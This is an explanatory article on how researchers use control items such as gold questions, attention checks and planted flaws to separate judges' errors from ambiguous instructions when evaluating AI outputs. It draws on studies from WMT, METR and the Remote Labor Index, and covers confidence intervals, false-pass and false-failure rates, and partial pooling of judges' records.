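# Using unambiguous control items to estimate how often judges of AI outputs make mistakes

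## Why judges disagree, and what a control item is for

Researchers often evaluate an AI system by asking judges, who can be people or language models, for verdicts on its outputs. A verdict can be as simple as yes or no. Judges often disagree, and control items can help explain why. A control item has a known, undisputed correct verdict. Researchers mix control items with the real items, which are the outputs they want to evaluate. The share of control items that judges get wrong shows roughly how often they make mistakes, and so how much of their disagreement mistakes could explain.

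Suppose two judges have to decide whether a twelve-page market report written by an AI system is fit to send to the client, and they disagree. The judge who said yes may have skipped the page where the sales figures contradict the summary. Or both judges may have read every page, but the instructions only asked for a report that is "clear and useful to a manager", and this one meets that standard for some managers but not others. The results file would look the same in both cases. Adding judges doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a seven-to-three split can come from three careless judges, from seven, or from ten careful judges answering a question with two defensible answers.

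Mistakes and ambiguous instructions need different remedies, though. Training, extra time or a majority vote can reduce mistakes. If the instructions allowed both verdicts, a majority vote only hides the ambiguity, and somebody has to rewrite the instructions or report the split. Much of the disagreement may have causes other than carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of human judgments on AI answers, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement. Pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Treating every item as having one right answer can also lead researchers to pick the wrong language model as a judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, found that the usual way of choosing a judge can select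 one that performs as much as 34% worse than the one a better method would select.

### Error, ambiguity and difficulty

An error is a verdict that the instructions rule out. The judge may have been tired, misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of an annotator who first marks it true that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then marks the same claim false the second time.

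An item is ambiguous when its instructions allow more than one correct verdict on it. Suppose someone asks an AI system to make a text "more engaging", and it adds two anecdotes and cuts a table. Even a careful judge has nothing to check against when deciding whether it succeeded. Forms that offer only yes and no make this worse, as Guerdan and colleagues point out. A judge who finds both answers reasonable still has to pick one, so two judges who see the item in the same way can give opposite answers.

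Judges also disagree on difficult items, which is why people confuse difficulty with ambiguity. An item's difficulty is how likely a careful judge is to miss the correct verdict when there is exactly one. For example, a program might be required to give the right weekday for any date up to 2199, but treat 2100 as a leap year. Many judges will pass it because it works on every date they are likely to try. But the bug is provable, and a judge who sees the faulty line has to change the verdict. As a rough test, careful judges will come to agree on a difficult item if they get more time, better tools or a pointer to the right line, but they can keep disagreeing on an ambiguous item until somebody changes the instructions.

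Coding tasks, like prose tasks, can be ambiguous as well as difficult. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes this problem in the original SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real software issues. Many of its task statements were vague enough to allow several valid interpretations, but the grading tests covered only one.

Some researchers group difficulty and ambiguity together. Chew and colleagues divide labelling error into parts that come from the item, the annotator's stable habits and situational factors such as fatigue. Their item term covers both blurred photographs and the sentence about a bird in a cage that can talk, where "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. A single term may well be enough to predict which items will cause trouble, but it doesn't help us interpret a disagreement, because a blurred photograph still shows one particular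 thing, while the sentence has two readings.

One way to find out why judges disagree is to ask them, which is roughly what Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators looked at 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose several labels, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, without names, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by a reason for it.

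On 188 of the 500 items the annotators rejected at least one label of their own in this way. But removing those labels only brought the average from about 1.76 different labels per item down to 1.50, so a good deal of the variation survived. (The researchers drew the items from a collection where earlier annotators had already disagreed, so neither figure is typical of ordinary data.)

Even this procedure leaves doubtful cases. According to one text, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and an annotator took this to contradict the statement that they can cost as much as $5. The annotator withdrew the label on second reading because the text gives only the low end of the price, but two of the other three annotators still accepted it. The second round also took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first. Control items take less work, but they give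 only an error rate for the whole group of judges and don't show which verdicts were wrong.

### Three kinds of control item

A gold question looks like an ordinary item but has an answer fixed in advance. If judges must say whether AI-written summaries match their sources, a gold question might be a summary whose only claim is that a company's revenue was $4 million, the figure given in the source. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, traces the idea to reCAPTCHA, the web test that gave each visitor one item with a known answer and one without, and didn't say which was which. The crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower offered tools for the same purpose and called the items "gold data".

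Liu and colleagues wanted to score individual workers so that the answers of reliable ones would count more. Comparing errors with disagreement uses control items for a different purpose but involves the same trade-off, because every control item takes time that a judge could have spent on a real one.

An attention check tests only whether the judge is reading and following instructions. For example, a line halfway down a page might ask the judge to answer "no" to the item regardless of the rest of the page. A judge can pass the check without any skill at the actual task.

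A planted flaw is a clear error that researchers deliberately put into an output so that they know the correct verdict. For example, if the instructions say that any wrong total means a "no", they might change one total in a sound financial report. An output with a planted flaw can serve as a gold question because it looks like the rest. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes errors in generated text that are wrong everywhere from errors that are wrong only for a given purpose. Formal wording, for example, is a fault only if the text was meant to be informal. A planted flaw of the second kind works only if the instructions state the purpose.

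### The inference and its assumptions

If an item has exactly one correct verdict, two judges who disagree about it can't both be right, so any disagreement comes from error. Researchers use such items as controls. The share of control items that judges get wrong is their baseline error rate. If the same judges are equally reliable on the real items, researchers can use this rate to estimate how much disagreement error alone would cause there. They attribute any disagreement beyond that to ambiguity.

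Estimating judges' error rate from control items works only if the control items are unambiguous, judges treat them like real items, and the error rate carries over to real items. The last assumption is called transfer.

Unambiguous control items are surprisingly hard to find. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 code changes written by AI systems and said whether they would accept them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. "Accept" seems to be the right verdict on all 47, but the maintainers accepted about 68% of them.

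METR treated that 68% acceptance rate as the noise level of its reviewers and divided the AI results by it, so a system with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. But some of the rejections of human changes were probably defensible. If all of them were errors, experienced maintainers would be getting about one verdict in three wrong on their own projects, which seems unlikely. The maintainers also rated around 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, and METR suspects that subjective standards play a part in whether a change gets the rest of the way. Counting defensible verdicts as errors makes the baseline error rate too high and the estimate of ambiguity too low.

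In the same study, the maintainers may have judged control items differently from the rest. They didn't know which changes came from humans, but METR acknowledges that they may have recognised some that were already part of the project. Judges who recognise a control item may take extra care over it or already know the answer. The error rate measured on control items is then too low, and errors on the real items are mistaken for ambiguity.

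Transfer deserves the most suspicion. Verdicts that nobody disputes are usually easy to reach. Lapses such as misclicks can happen on any item, but ability errors, which judges make because an item is too difficult for them, will rarely appear on easy ones. Planting errors doesn't solve this problem by itself. Weber-Genzel and colleagues note that the artificial errors researchers inject into datasets tend to be easy to spot.

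### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans and 3D models. For each project, three judges each compare the AI system's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority verdict stands. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that judges agreed on 94.4% of these pass-or-fail verdicts.

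We can't learn much from that figure about how judges handle work that might deserve a pass, because almost everything failed. The best system passed on 2.5% of the projects, and the failures included corrupted files and an 8-second video where the client had asked for 8 minutes. Two judges who each passed 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. When judges compared two AI versions of the same project and could also call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, though they rarely preferred opposite versions (5.9%).

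Two of the researchers also re-judged 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case where judges had wrongly failed the AI system's work, so the true rate of such errors is probably below 5.8%. This estimate resembles a baseline from control items and has the same limit, because most of the work judged had glaring faults.

AI work has since become much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a pass rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for that later model. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to agree less as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time. This is good advice if the new disagreements arise because the work is harder to judge.

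Some disagreements surely come from mistakes. In one project GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D file to avoid being fooled by the picture. In another project Fable 5 designed a ring that the Center for AI Safety calls unprofessional because of its low-effort rounded prongs. If reasonable clients would differ on whether to send it back for that, giving judges more time won't make them agree. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that little is known about how the organisers get judges to think like a paying customer instead of going by superficial features.

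A judge calibrated on weak work may also be inaccurate on better work, as happened in the later results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted its threshold until it passed about 3% of earlier models' work, close to the human figure of 3.3%. On newer, unseen work, it passed 17.9% for GPT-5.5, where human judges passed 6.25%, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, where they passed 8.33%. Its pass rates were therefore two to three times the human rates. Nobody used control items here, and human judges may not fail in the same way.

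### An invented study

In a hypothetical study, ten judges read AI-written reports and mark each one as fit or unfit to send to a client. Each judge also gets 20 control items mixed in with the real reports, for a total of 200 control judgments. Ten of these are wrong, so the baseline error rate, *e*, is 10/200, or 5%.

On the real reports, two randomly chosen judges give different verdicts on the same report 30% of the time. This rate is the pairwise disagreement, *D*. The excess disagreement is the part of *D* that the baseline error rate alone would not produce. If two judges are each wrong on 5% of unambiguous items, they can differ on at most 10% of them, because at least one judge must be wrong whenever they differ. At least 20 of the 30 percentage points are therefore excess, and the inference is that they come from ambiguity in the instructions.

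All of this depends on the 5%, which comes from items that nobody disputes. If the judges were wrong about the real reports four times as often (20% of the time), and independently of one another, errors alone could produce the whole 30%.

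## How control items are made and checked for ambiguity

The reliability of the 5% error rate in the invented study depends on the control items, so researchers need a way to write items with only one correct verdict. Someone other than the writer should then check each item, because the writer is likely to miss a second reading.

### Ways of making control items

The most direct method is to ask experts for verdicts on real outputs and keep the outputs on which they agree. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) raised two concerns about this method in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Experts also disagree with one another, so a judge who disagrees with an expert may still be reliable. And if researchers keep only the judges who match the experts, those judges will agree with one another more, even if they are no better at judging.

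Researchers can write control items so that each has one clear right answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of such yes-or-no questions for *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which tested whether language models contradict themselves. One type of question asked whether one place lies south of another. They kept only facts found in at least two sources and required a margin between the values being compared, such as at least one degree between cities or two years between release dates. They also chose little-known places and people so that the questions would still be hard. Control items for AI-written reports can use a margin too. A total that is wrong by a third is more clearly an error than one that is off by a rounding error.

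An attention check is easier to make, because its instruction fixes the correct verdict, but it detects only lapses of attention. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) instead required workers who said that none of the listed answers applied to explain why, since "none" was otherwise the quickest answer. This discourages carelessness, but it can't give an error rate, because nobody has fixed the correct answer in advance.

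Researchers should plant flaws only in sound outputs. If the original already deserved to fail, a judge can fail the damaged copy without noticing the planted flaw.

Researchers can also leave a sound passage unchanged and attach a note falsely claiming that it contains an error. The judge should reject this claim. This method suits studies in which judges review criticism from a colleague or a language model.

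### Flawed items and sound items

A study needs both flawed and sound reports among its control items. If all 20 control items in the invented study had planted flaws, a judge who marked every report unfit to send would have a perfect record, as would a judge who approved every report if all 20 were sound.

Items that clearly pass are harder to make than items that clearly fail, because one undeniable flaw can be enough to fail an output, while a clear pass requires that no careful judge could find a serious fault. METR ran into this problem with human code changes that projects had already accepted.

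Long translations cause the same problem. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how far human annotators agreed on which translations contained no errors. The average overlap between two annotators was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no translations in common) to 1 (exactly the same translations). They think the likely cause is small imperfections in nearly perfect text, which one annotator counts as errors and another lets pass. Annotators overlapped more when they marked serious errors (0.45) than minor ones (0.33). A sound control item is therefore less likely to be ambiguous if judges are instructed to look for distortions of meaning rather than for any error.

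### Control items at WMT

Machine translation researchers have used control items on a large scale for years. At WMT, an annual conference that runs a competition between translation systems, human judges have scored translations from 0 to 100. Nobody can say that a translation deserves 73 and not 78, so researchers can't set a correct score in advance. But they can make a control item from two translations if it is clear which should score higher.

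In a design by Graham and colleagues, each crowd worker scored 100 sentences. Thirty were controls, each paired with a machine translation elsewhere in the set: ten exact repeats, ten damaged copies ("bad references") and ten human translations of the same source text ("good references"). The two items in each pair were 40 to 60 judgments apart, and workers couldn't go back. A conscientious worker should give a repeat about the same score as the original machine translation, a damaged copy a lower score and a human translation a higher one.

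The damage had to lower quality without being obvious at a glance, so the researchers picked two words at random and duplicated them elsewhere in the sentence. WMT later replaced a phrase with one of the same length from an unrelated human translation. Knowles and Lo (2024) explain in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* that the inserted phrase is usually fluent in itself, so judges have to read the full sentence to be sure something is wrong.

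Repeated items show how much a judge's scores vary when the text stays the same. If a judge gives the same sentence 60 and then 70, a ten-point drop on a damaged copy is poor evidence that the judge noticed the damage. Graham and colleagues therefore tested whether each worker's drops on damaged copies were reliably larger than the differences on repeats, and only 13.1% of workers passed. Some of the others were surely careless, but a worker who has scored only a few pairs can also fail for lack of data.

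Control items take up a good deal of the judges' time, accounting for about a quarter of the scores in the 2018 WMT data. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) reports about 265,000 scores for ordinary outputs, 37,000 for damaged copies, 26,000 for repeats and 26,000 for good references, though WMT also counted the repeats towards the systems' results.

Good reference translations have become less useful as control items as machine translation has improved. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, note that the human translation came top in only two of eight language pairs at WMT 2023, so a judge who prefers the machine's version may be right. From 2020 to 2022, WMT used only damaged copies to check judges of translations out of English.

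Damaging a sentence can also lower the scores judges give to intact sentences after it. In 2022 judges scored sentences in the context of a document, and some documents appeared twice, once intact and once with several sentences damaged. Knowles and Lo compared the scores for the sentences that were identical in both versions. Judges scored those that followed a damaged sentence 1.9 points lower on average than in the intact document. There was no such drop for sentences before the damage. The effect is small, but it is a reason not to use the untouched parts of a damaged document as sound control items.

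### When judges lower the score but don't mark the error

*Error Span Annotation* mainly compares two ways of judging English-to-German translations. Under the older protocol, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark each error with its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), judges mark only the severity of each error, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

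Kocmi and colleagues planted flaws by replacing part of a translation with the same number of random words. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each judge saw both versions among 100 passages. These items are gold questions with planted flaws, because a judge passes them by doing the ordinary task, though translation researchers call them attention checks.

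In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) repeated the test with a language model that marked suspected errors in advance. They made sure the model left the planted errors unmarked, so a judge who trusted it blindly would miss them.

| Protocol | Original scored higher than damaged copy | Planted error marked |
|---|---|---|
| ESA | 86% | 56% |
| MQM | 78% | 76% |
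| ESA with AI suggestions | 76% | 71% |

Under ESA, judges often gave the damaged copy a lower score without marking the error. Kocmi and colleagues explain that this is possible because ESA judges choose the score themselves. Under MQM, an unmarked error has no effect on the score, so the two percentages are almost the same. Ties probably account for some of the difference between 86% and 78%, since ties count as failures and MQM produces more of them. The judges also differed, since those using MQM were professionals with experience of the protocol, while those using ESA were translators or bilingual speakers.

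A baseline error rate depends heavily on how errors are measured. The same ESA judges, on the same items, were wrong 14% of the time by their scores and 44% of the time by their marks. Researchers should count errors in the kind of verdict they will use on the real items. If they need to decide whether a report is fit to send, a judge who says "unfit" without pointing to the planted flaw has still given the correct verdict, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

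Control items can also change how judges work. In the AI-assisted study, judges accepted 84% of the AI's suggestions in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after it. The rate presumably fell because they had caught the AI missing something obvious. Judges may also recognise control items and treat them differently from real ones.

These methods are now easy to apply. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a free evaluation platform that includes attention checks and shows organisers how often judges pass them. WMT is using the platform for its 2026 evaluation.

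### False accusations

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite mistake. Professional translators reviewed translations in which an earlier judge had marked errors, and they could delete, change or add marks. In one document for each language pair, the researchers added false marks. They randomly picked one or two words that none of three earlier judges had marked, and labelled them as a major error of a random type. To hide the false marks, they mixed them with the genuine marks of the judge who had found the most errors.

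The translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 24.8% in English-to-German, averaged across individuals. The researchers had expected them to keep almost none. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few translators kept many of the false marks, including one who kept 78.8%.

A few of the randomly placed "false" marks may have landed on real errors that all three judges had missed. Judges do miss errors; when the translators reviewed their own earlier work, they added 30% to 41% as many errors as they had marked the first time. Missed errors could account for part of the 8.8%, but they can't explain why one translator accepted nearly four in five false marks.

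### Checking that an item has one answer

In a blind second review, someone who doesn't know the intended verdict reads each candidate item and judges whether more than one verdict is defensible. Arcuschin and colleagues did this after filtering their questions automatically. A language model looked for second readings of each question, then checked that answering yes to both the question and its reverse, or no to both, would be a contradiction. The researchers refined the process over five rounds of inspection. One of them then labelled 400 question pairs without seeing the filter's verdicts, and called a question ambiguous whenever in doubt.

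One reviewer judged 2.0% of 200 pairs from the finished dataset to be still ambiguous, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. The reviewer could see the facts that the pipeline had retrieved for each question, which may have made the intended answer look more natural. The filter was deliberately strict. On a separate set of questions, it caught 45 of the 56 that the reviewer found ambiguous, but also threw out 73 that the reviewer found clear. This strictness is sensible for control items, since discarding a clear one does little harm.

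Even a few ambiguous items can distort a low error rate. Suppose that ten of the 200 control judgments in the invented study (5%) concern reports with two defensible verdicts. If the judges split evenly on them, five of those verdicts will wrongly count as errors, making up half of the study's ten errors.

Reviewers who give one verdict may not mention that the other is also reasonable, so it helps to ask them. Dumitrache and colleagues asked workers to tick every relation that a medical sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence reported that erythromycin had failed to cure syphilis in a pregnant woman. A worker could tick both that the drug treats syphilis and that doctors should avoid it in this case. A single-choice form would have hidden one of these readings. Reviewers of candidate control items could likewise tick "fit", "unfit" or both, and researchers would then drop any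 item for which a reviewer ticks both and can explain why.

### How much agreement is enough

Researchers can also give candidate items to several annotators and keep the ones they all agree on. A calculation in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) suggests that two annotators are rarely enough.

Their model divides items into easy and hard. Annotators always agree on easy items, but on hard ones each effectively flips a fair coin, so they sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two annotators give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items and agree on 900. The 100 items on which they disagree must all be hard. Two fair coins match half the time, so about 100 of the 900 agreements should also be on hard items, for a total of about 200 hard items.

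The hidden number could be higher. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman start by treating every possible number of hard items as equally likely, then calculate how probable each is given the 100 disagreements. Their upper bound, at 95% confidence, is 125 chance agreements, nearly 14% of the 900. Yet kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 0.8 in this example, which researchers usually consider good.

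If annotators' answers on hard items are like fair coin flips, the chance that all *k* annotators agree on a hard item is (1/2)^(*k*−1), so each extra annotator halves it. With a third annotator, the same 200 hard items should produce about 50 lucky agreements instead of 100, and the upper bound falls to 7.7% of the agreed items. If five annotators all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, at most 5% of those 660 are hard, at the same level of confidence. Two annotators could reach that 5% bound only if they disagreed on at most 33 of 1,000 items.

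The coin model assumes that annotators judge independently, but real annotators can share a blind spot. For example, five reviewers might all wrongly pass a program that mishandles the year 2100. Planted flaws are safer because researchers know about them even if every reviewer misses them.

Items described as "hard" may be ambiguous, or they may be difficult but have a single correct answer. Keeping only items with unanimous labels removes most of both kinds. The resulting control items are less ambiguous but also easier than the real items, which makes it harder to justify applying the error rate measured on them to the real items.

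### Tasks with several right answers

Dumitrache and colleagues object to the assumption, common in crowdsourcing, that every question has one right answer. In one of their tasks, workers chose keywords for recorded sounds. One worker described a sound as a balloon popping and another as a gunshot, and either description could reasonably apply. If researchers used a gold question that accepted only "gunshot", they would treat the first worker as careless. If they then dismissed everyone who failed it, they would also discard the evidence that the sound was ambiguous.

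Using experts doesn't remove the problem. The people who had uploaded the sounds supplied far fewer keywords than the crowd, and the two sets barely overlapped. Knowles and Lo point out that the ideal translation in one dialect may be an error in another. An expert's answer key can therefore penalise a competent speaker of a different dialect.

The objection holds only for badly chosen control items. A task with several right answers usually has wrong ones too. Nobody could defend "violin" as a description of that bang, so researchers could fairly use it as a false label and see who accepts it. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman similarly argue that a gold standard should contain only settled cases. Hard cases are useful for improving the theory behind the labels, but they aren't a fair test until the theory determines which label is correct.

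Researchers who use control items in this way need a verdict that everyone would rule out, but they don't have to assume that each real item has only one answer. If the question is which of two good poems is more moving, they may have to damage one of the poems to get such a verdict.

### Long agentic work

AI agents now carry out multi-step tasks and deliver whole software projects or folders of documents. Sound control items are especially hard to find for such work, because each extra page could give someone grounds for a defensible complaint. Suppose each page of a report independently has a 2% chance of containing something that a careful client could reasonably reject. A one-page report then has a 98% chance of containing nothing to reject, but a 50-page report has only about a 36% chance.

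Flawed items have a different problem. The planted flaw must be serious enough to make the whole work unfit. A string of random words clearly ruins a sentence, but a 50-page report with one wrong figure in an appendix may still be fit to send. Judges could be told to mark any report with a wrong figure "unfit", but they would have to apply that rule to the real reports too, even if no client would be so strict. A missing chapter would make a report unfit without any special rule, but hardly any judge would overlook it.

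The parts of a long piece of work also depend on one another. If researchers change one total in a financial model, the chart and the summary will contradict it, which gives judges several chances to notice the error. If they also change the chart and the summary to match, judges may be able to find the error only by checking the source data. A judge who runs out of time before reaching the flaw has not clearly made a mistake, unless the instructions required a complete check and allowed enough time for it.

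Control items of this length also take up a lot of judges' time. If each verdict takes three hours, 20 control items will take each judge 60 hours. Researchers can save time by asking about one component, such as whether the totals in a single spreadsheet are right. The error rate will then apply to that narrower question, and researchers will still have to show that it is informative about verdicts on the whole output.

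## Estimating the baseline error rate and its uncertainty

The 5% baseline error rate in the invented study comes from 10 errors in 200 control judgments (20 per judge). With a different set of control items, the same judges might have made 6 errors or 15. Researchers therefore need a range of plausible error rates as well as the 5% estimate.

The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives an interval from 2.0% to 8.0%. But this method is very unreliable when errors are rare, because it calculates the standard error from the estimate itself and so gives a judge with no observed errors an interval from 0% to 0%.

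The Wilson interval avoids this problem by including every possible true rate *p* for which the observed 5% lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200) of *p*. It runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several kinds of interval on simulated evaluation data. With 100 data points, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals came close to 95% even in smaller samples.

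The width of the interval matters for the study's conclusion. If the true error rate is 9%, errors alone could make two judges differ on up to 18% of unambiguous items, compared with up to 10% if the rate is 5%.

A single judge's record is much less informative. A judge with a true error rate of 14% has about a 5% chance (0.86^20) of getting 20 items in a row right, so a perfect record on 20 items is compatible with any true rate up to about 14%. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) compares a worker who gets 1 task in 3 wrong with one who gets 10 in 30 wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but the first may just have been unlucky. The Wilson interval is 6% to 79% for the first worker and 19% to 51% for the second.

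### When a few judges make most of the errors

The interval from 2.7% to 9.0% assumes that the 200 judgments are independent. Suppose two judges made five errors each and the other eight made none. If all ten had a true error rate of 5%, the chance that any of them made five or more errors would be only about 2.5%. These two are probably less reliable than the rest, so the baseline depends on how many judges like them the study happened to recruit. The baseline would have been 2.5% with one such judge and 7.5% with three.

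A clustered standard error takes this into account. The judges made one error each on average, so the two careless judges are each four errors above average and the other eight are each one below. Squaring these differences, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by 200 gives √40/200, or 3.2 percentage points. This is about twice the earlier standard error, so the 200 judgments give only about as much information as 48 independent ones. A Wilson interval for 48 judgments runs from about 1.5% to 15%.

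Even this interval is rough, because ten judges are too few to show how much judges vary. If each judge had made exactly one error, the clustered formula would give a standard error of zero, which can't be right. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also produced unreliable intervals in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate worked at every sample size.

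In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) describe the underlying mistake as inflating the units of analysis. Researchers drawing conclusions about people in general should count the people they tested, not the observations of each person.

The wider interval is right if the ten judges represent a larger pool, for instance because other people will judge the real items. But if the same ten judge all the real items in equal shares, researchers need only those ten judges' average error rate. They don't need to allow for another round of recruitment bringing in more or fewer careless judges, so the original interval is about right.

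Errors can also cluster on items. If all the judges saw the same 20 control items and eight of the ten errors were on one of them, a different set of 20 might have produced almost no errors. Researchers should check whether such an item can reasonably be interpreted another way before they count its errors.

### False passes and false failures

A judge can wrongly pass a flawed report or wrongly fail a sound one. If half of the control judgments in the invented study concern sound reports and half concern flawed ones, the ten errors might divide like this:

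| | Judged fit | Judged unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound control items | 98 | 2 (false failures) |
| Flawed control items | 8 (false passes) | 92 |

The false-failure rate is 2% and the false-pass rate is 8%. The overall rate of 5% is their average because the study used equal numbers of sound and flawed items. If 90% of the real reports are sound, the same judges will be wrong on 2.6% of them (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8%). If 90% are flawed, they will be wrong on 7.4%. The overall error rate can therefore differ between the controls and the real items even when the judges' false-failure and false-pass rates are the same on both.

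The mix of control items matters a lot when judges are much better at one kind of item than the other. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had already marked feedback from six of the AI systems as valid or invalid. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time. On control items that were half valid and half invalid, the same judge would be right only about 60% of the time.

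The mix of valid and invalid feedback can change which judge looks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other model, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback. At these rates, it would be less accurate than the more agreeable judge on the real mix, at about 82%, but more accurate on an even mix, at about 69%.

Separate false-pass and false-failure rates also reveal judges who ignore the item. A judge who passes 90% of reports at random has a false-pass rate of 90% and a false-failure rate of 10%. If nine in ten control items are sound, this judge's overall error rate is only 18%, which might look acceptable. Whenever the two rates add up to 100%, the verdicts contain no information about whether the items are sound.

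*Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) found that the distinction also matters for human judges. The researchers fitted statistical models to verdicts from five dentists on about 4,000 X-rays and from nearly 200 online workers on about 3,000 pairs of sentences. For both datasets, models with separate rates for positive and negative items predicted verdicts better than otherwise similar models with one rate per judge.

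Separate rates are less precise, because each comes from only half of the control judgments. The Wilson interval is 4.1% to 15.0% for false passes and 0.6% to 7.0% for false failures. Researchers also need to know the mix of sound and flawed reports among the real items, which is often what the study is trying to find out. They can at least calculate the error rate for several plausible mixes. (The same two rates can help correct the pass rate from a model judge, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains.)

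### Combining the judges' records

The 5% estimate comes from complete pooling, which adds up all the judges' errors and treats the judges as equally reliable. With no pooling, each judge has a separate rate, so in the clustered example two judges have a rate of 25% and eight have a rate of 0%. The zeros are hard to believe after only 20 items each, and the two high rates may be partly due to bad luck.

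Partial pooling moves each judge's estimated error rate towards the group's. One way to do this is to add the same number of imaginary control items to each judge's results, with errors at the group rate. With 40 extra items and a 5% group rate, each judge starts with two errors in 40. A judge with no errors in 20 real judgments then has an estimated rate of 2/60, or 3.3%, and a judge with five errors in 20 has 7/60, or 11.7%. If the judges' error rates are more similar, the number of extra items should be larger, which moves each estimate further towards 5%.

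A hierarchical model estimates from the data how strongly to pull the individual rates toward the group average. A tutorial from the statistical software project Stan illustrates this with 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, a rate of 0.40, while the rate for the whole group was about 0.27. Partial pooling lowered his estimate to 0.32. His rate over the rest of the season was 0.35, which was closer to the partially pooled estimate than to his earlier rate or the group rate.

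But the amount of shrinkage was uncertain. A second hierarchical model, with different assumptions about how players vary, lowered Clemente's estimate to 0.29. Data from 18 players with 45 attempts each weren't enough to determine how much to shrink the estimates, and data from ten judges with 20 items each won't be either, so researchers should try more than one reasonable model.

Partial pooling helps most when each judge has rated few items. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) compared models of how well annotators identify species. The models with partial pooling gave more accurate estimates and more reliable intervals, especially when there were few annotations. With very sparse data, a simple model with partial pooling also did better than a more complex one. Partial pooling can also be used when false-pass and false-failure rates are estimated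 separately. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes a model that partially pools each judge's whole table of errors.

If every judge does the same number of real items, the group's average error rate may be all that researchers need. If workloads differ, they need individual rates. For example, if the two careless judges gave half of the verdicts on real reports, the average error rate across all verdicts on those reports would be 7.5% with the partially pooled rates above, not 5%. Uneven workloads are common. A reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues on control questions objected that it assumed equal workloads, whereas in most crowdsourcing a few workers do many tasks and most do only a few.

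### How many control items to use

That 2013 paper is about how many control items to use when each one takes the place of a real item. It deals with continuous estimates, such as prices or the points difference in a football game, rather than yes-or-no verdicts. In its simplest model, each worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias, such as a tendency to guess too low, and random noise.

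Each worker answers ℓ items, of which *k* are controls. Liu and colleagues first consider a two-stage estimator, which works out each worker's bias from the control items alone, then subtracts it from that worker's answers on the real items and averages the results. The expected squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

(1 + 1/*k*) / (ℓ − *k*).

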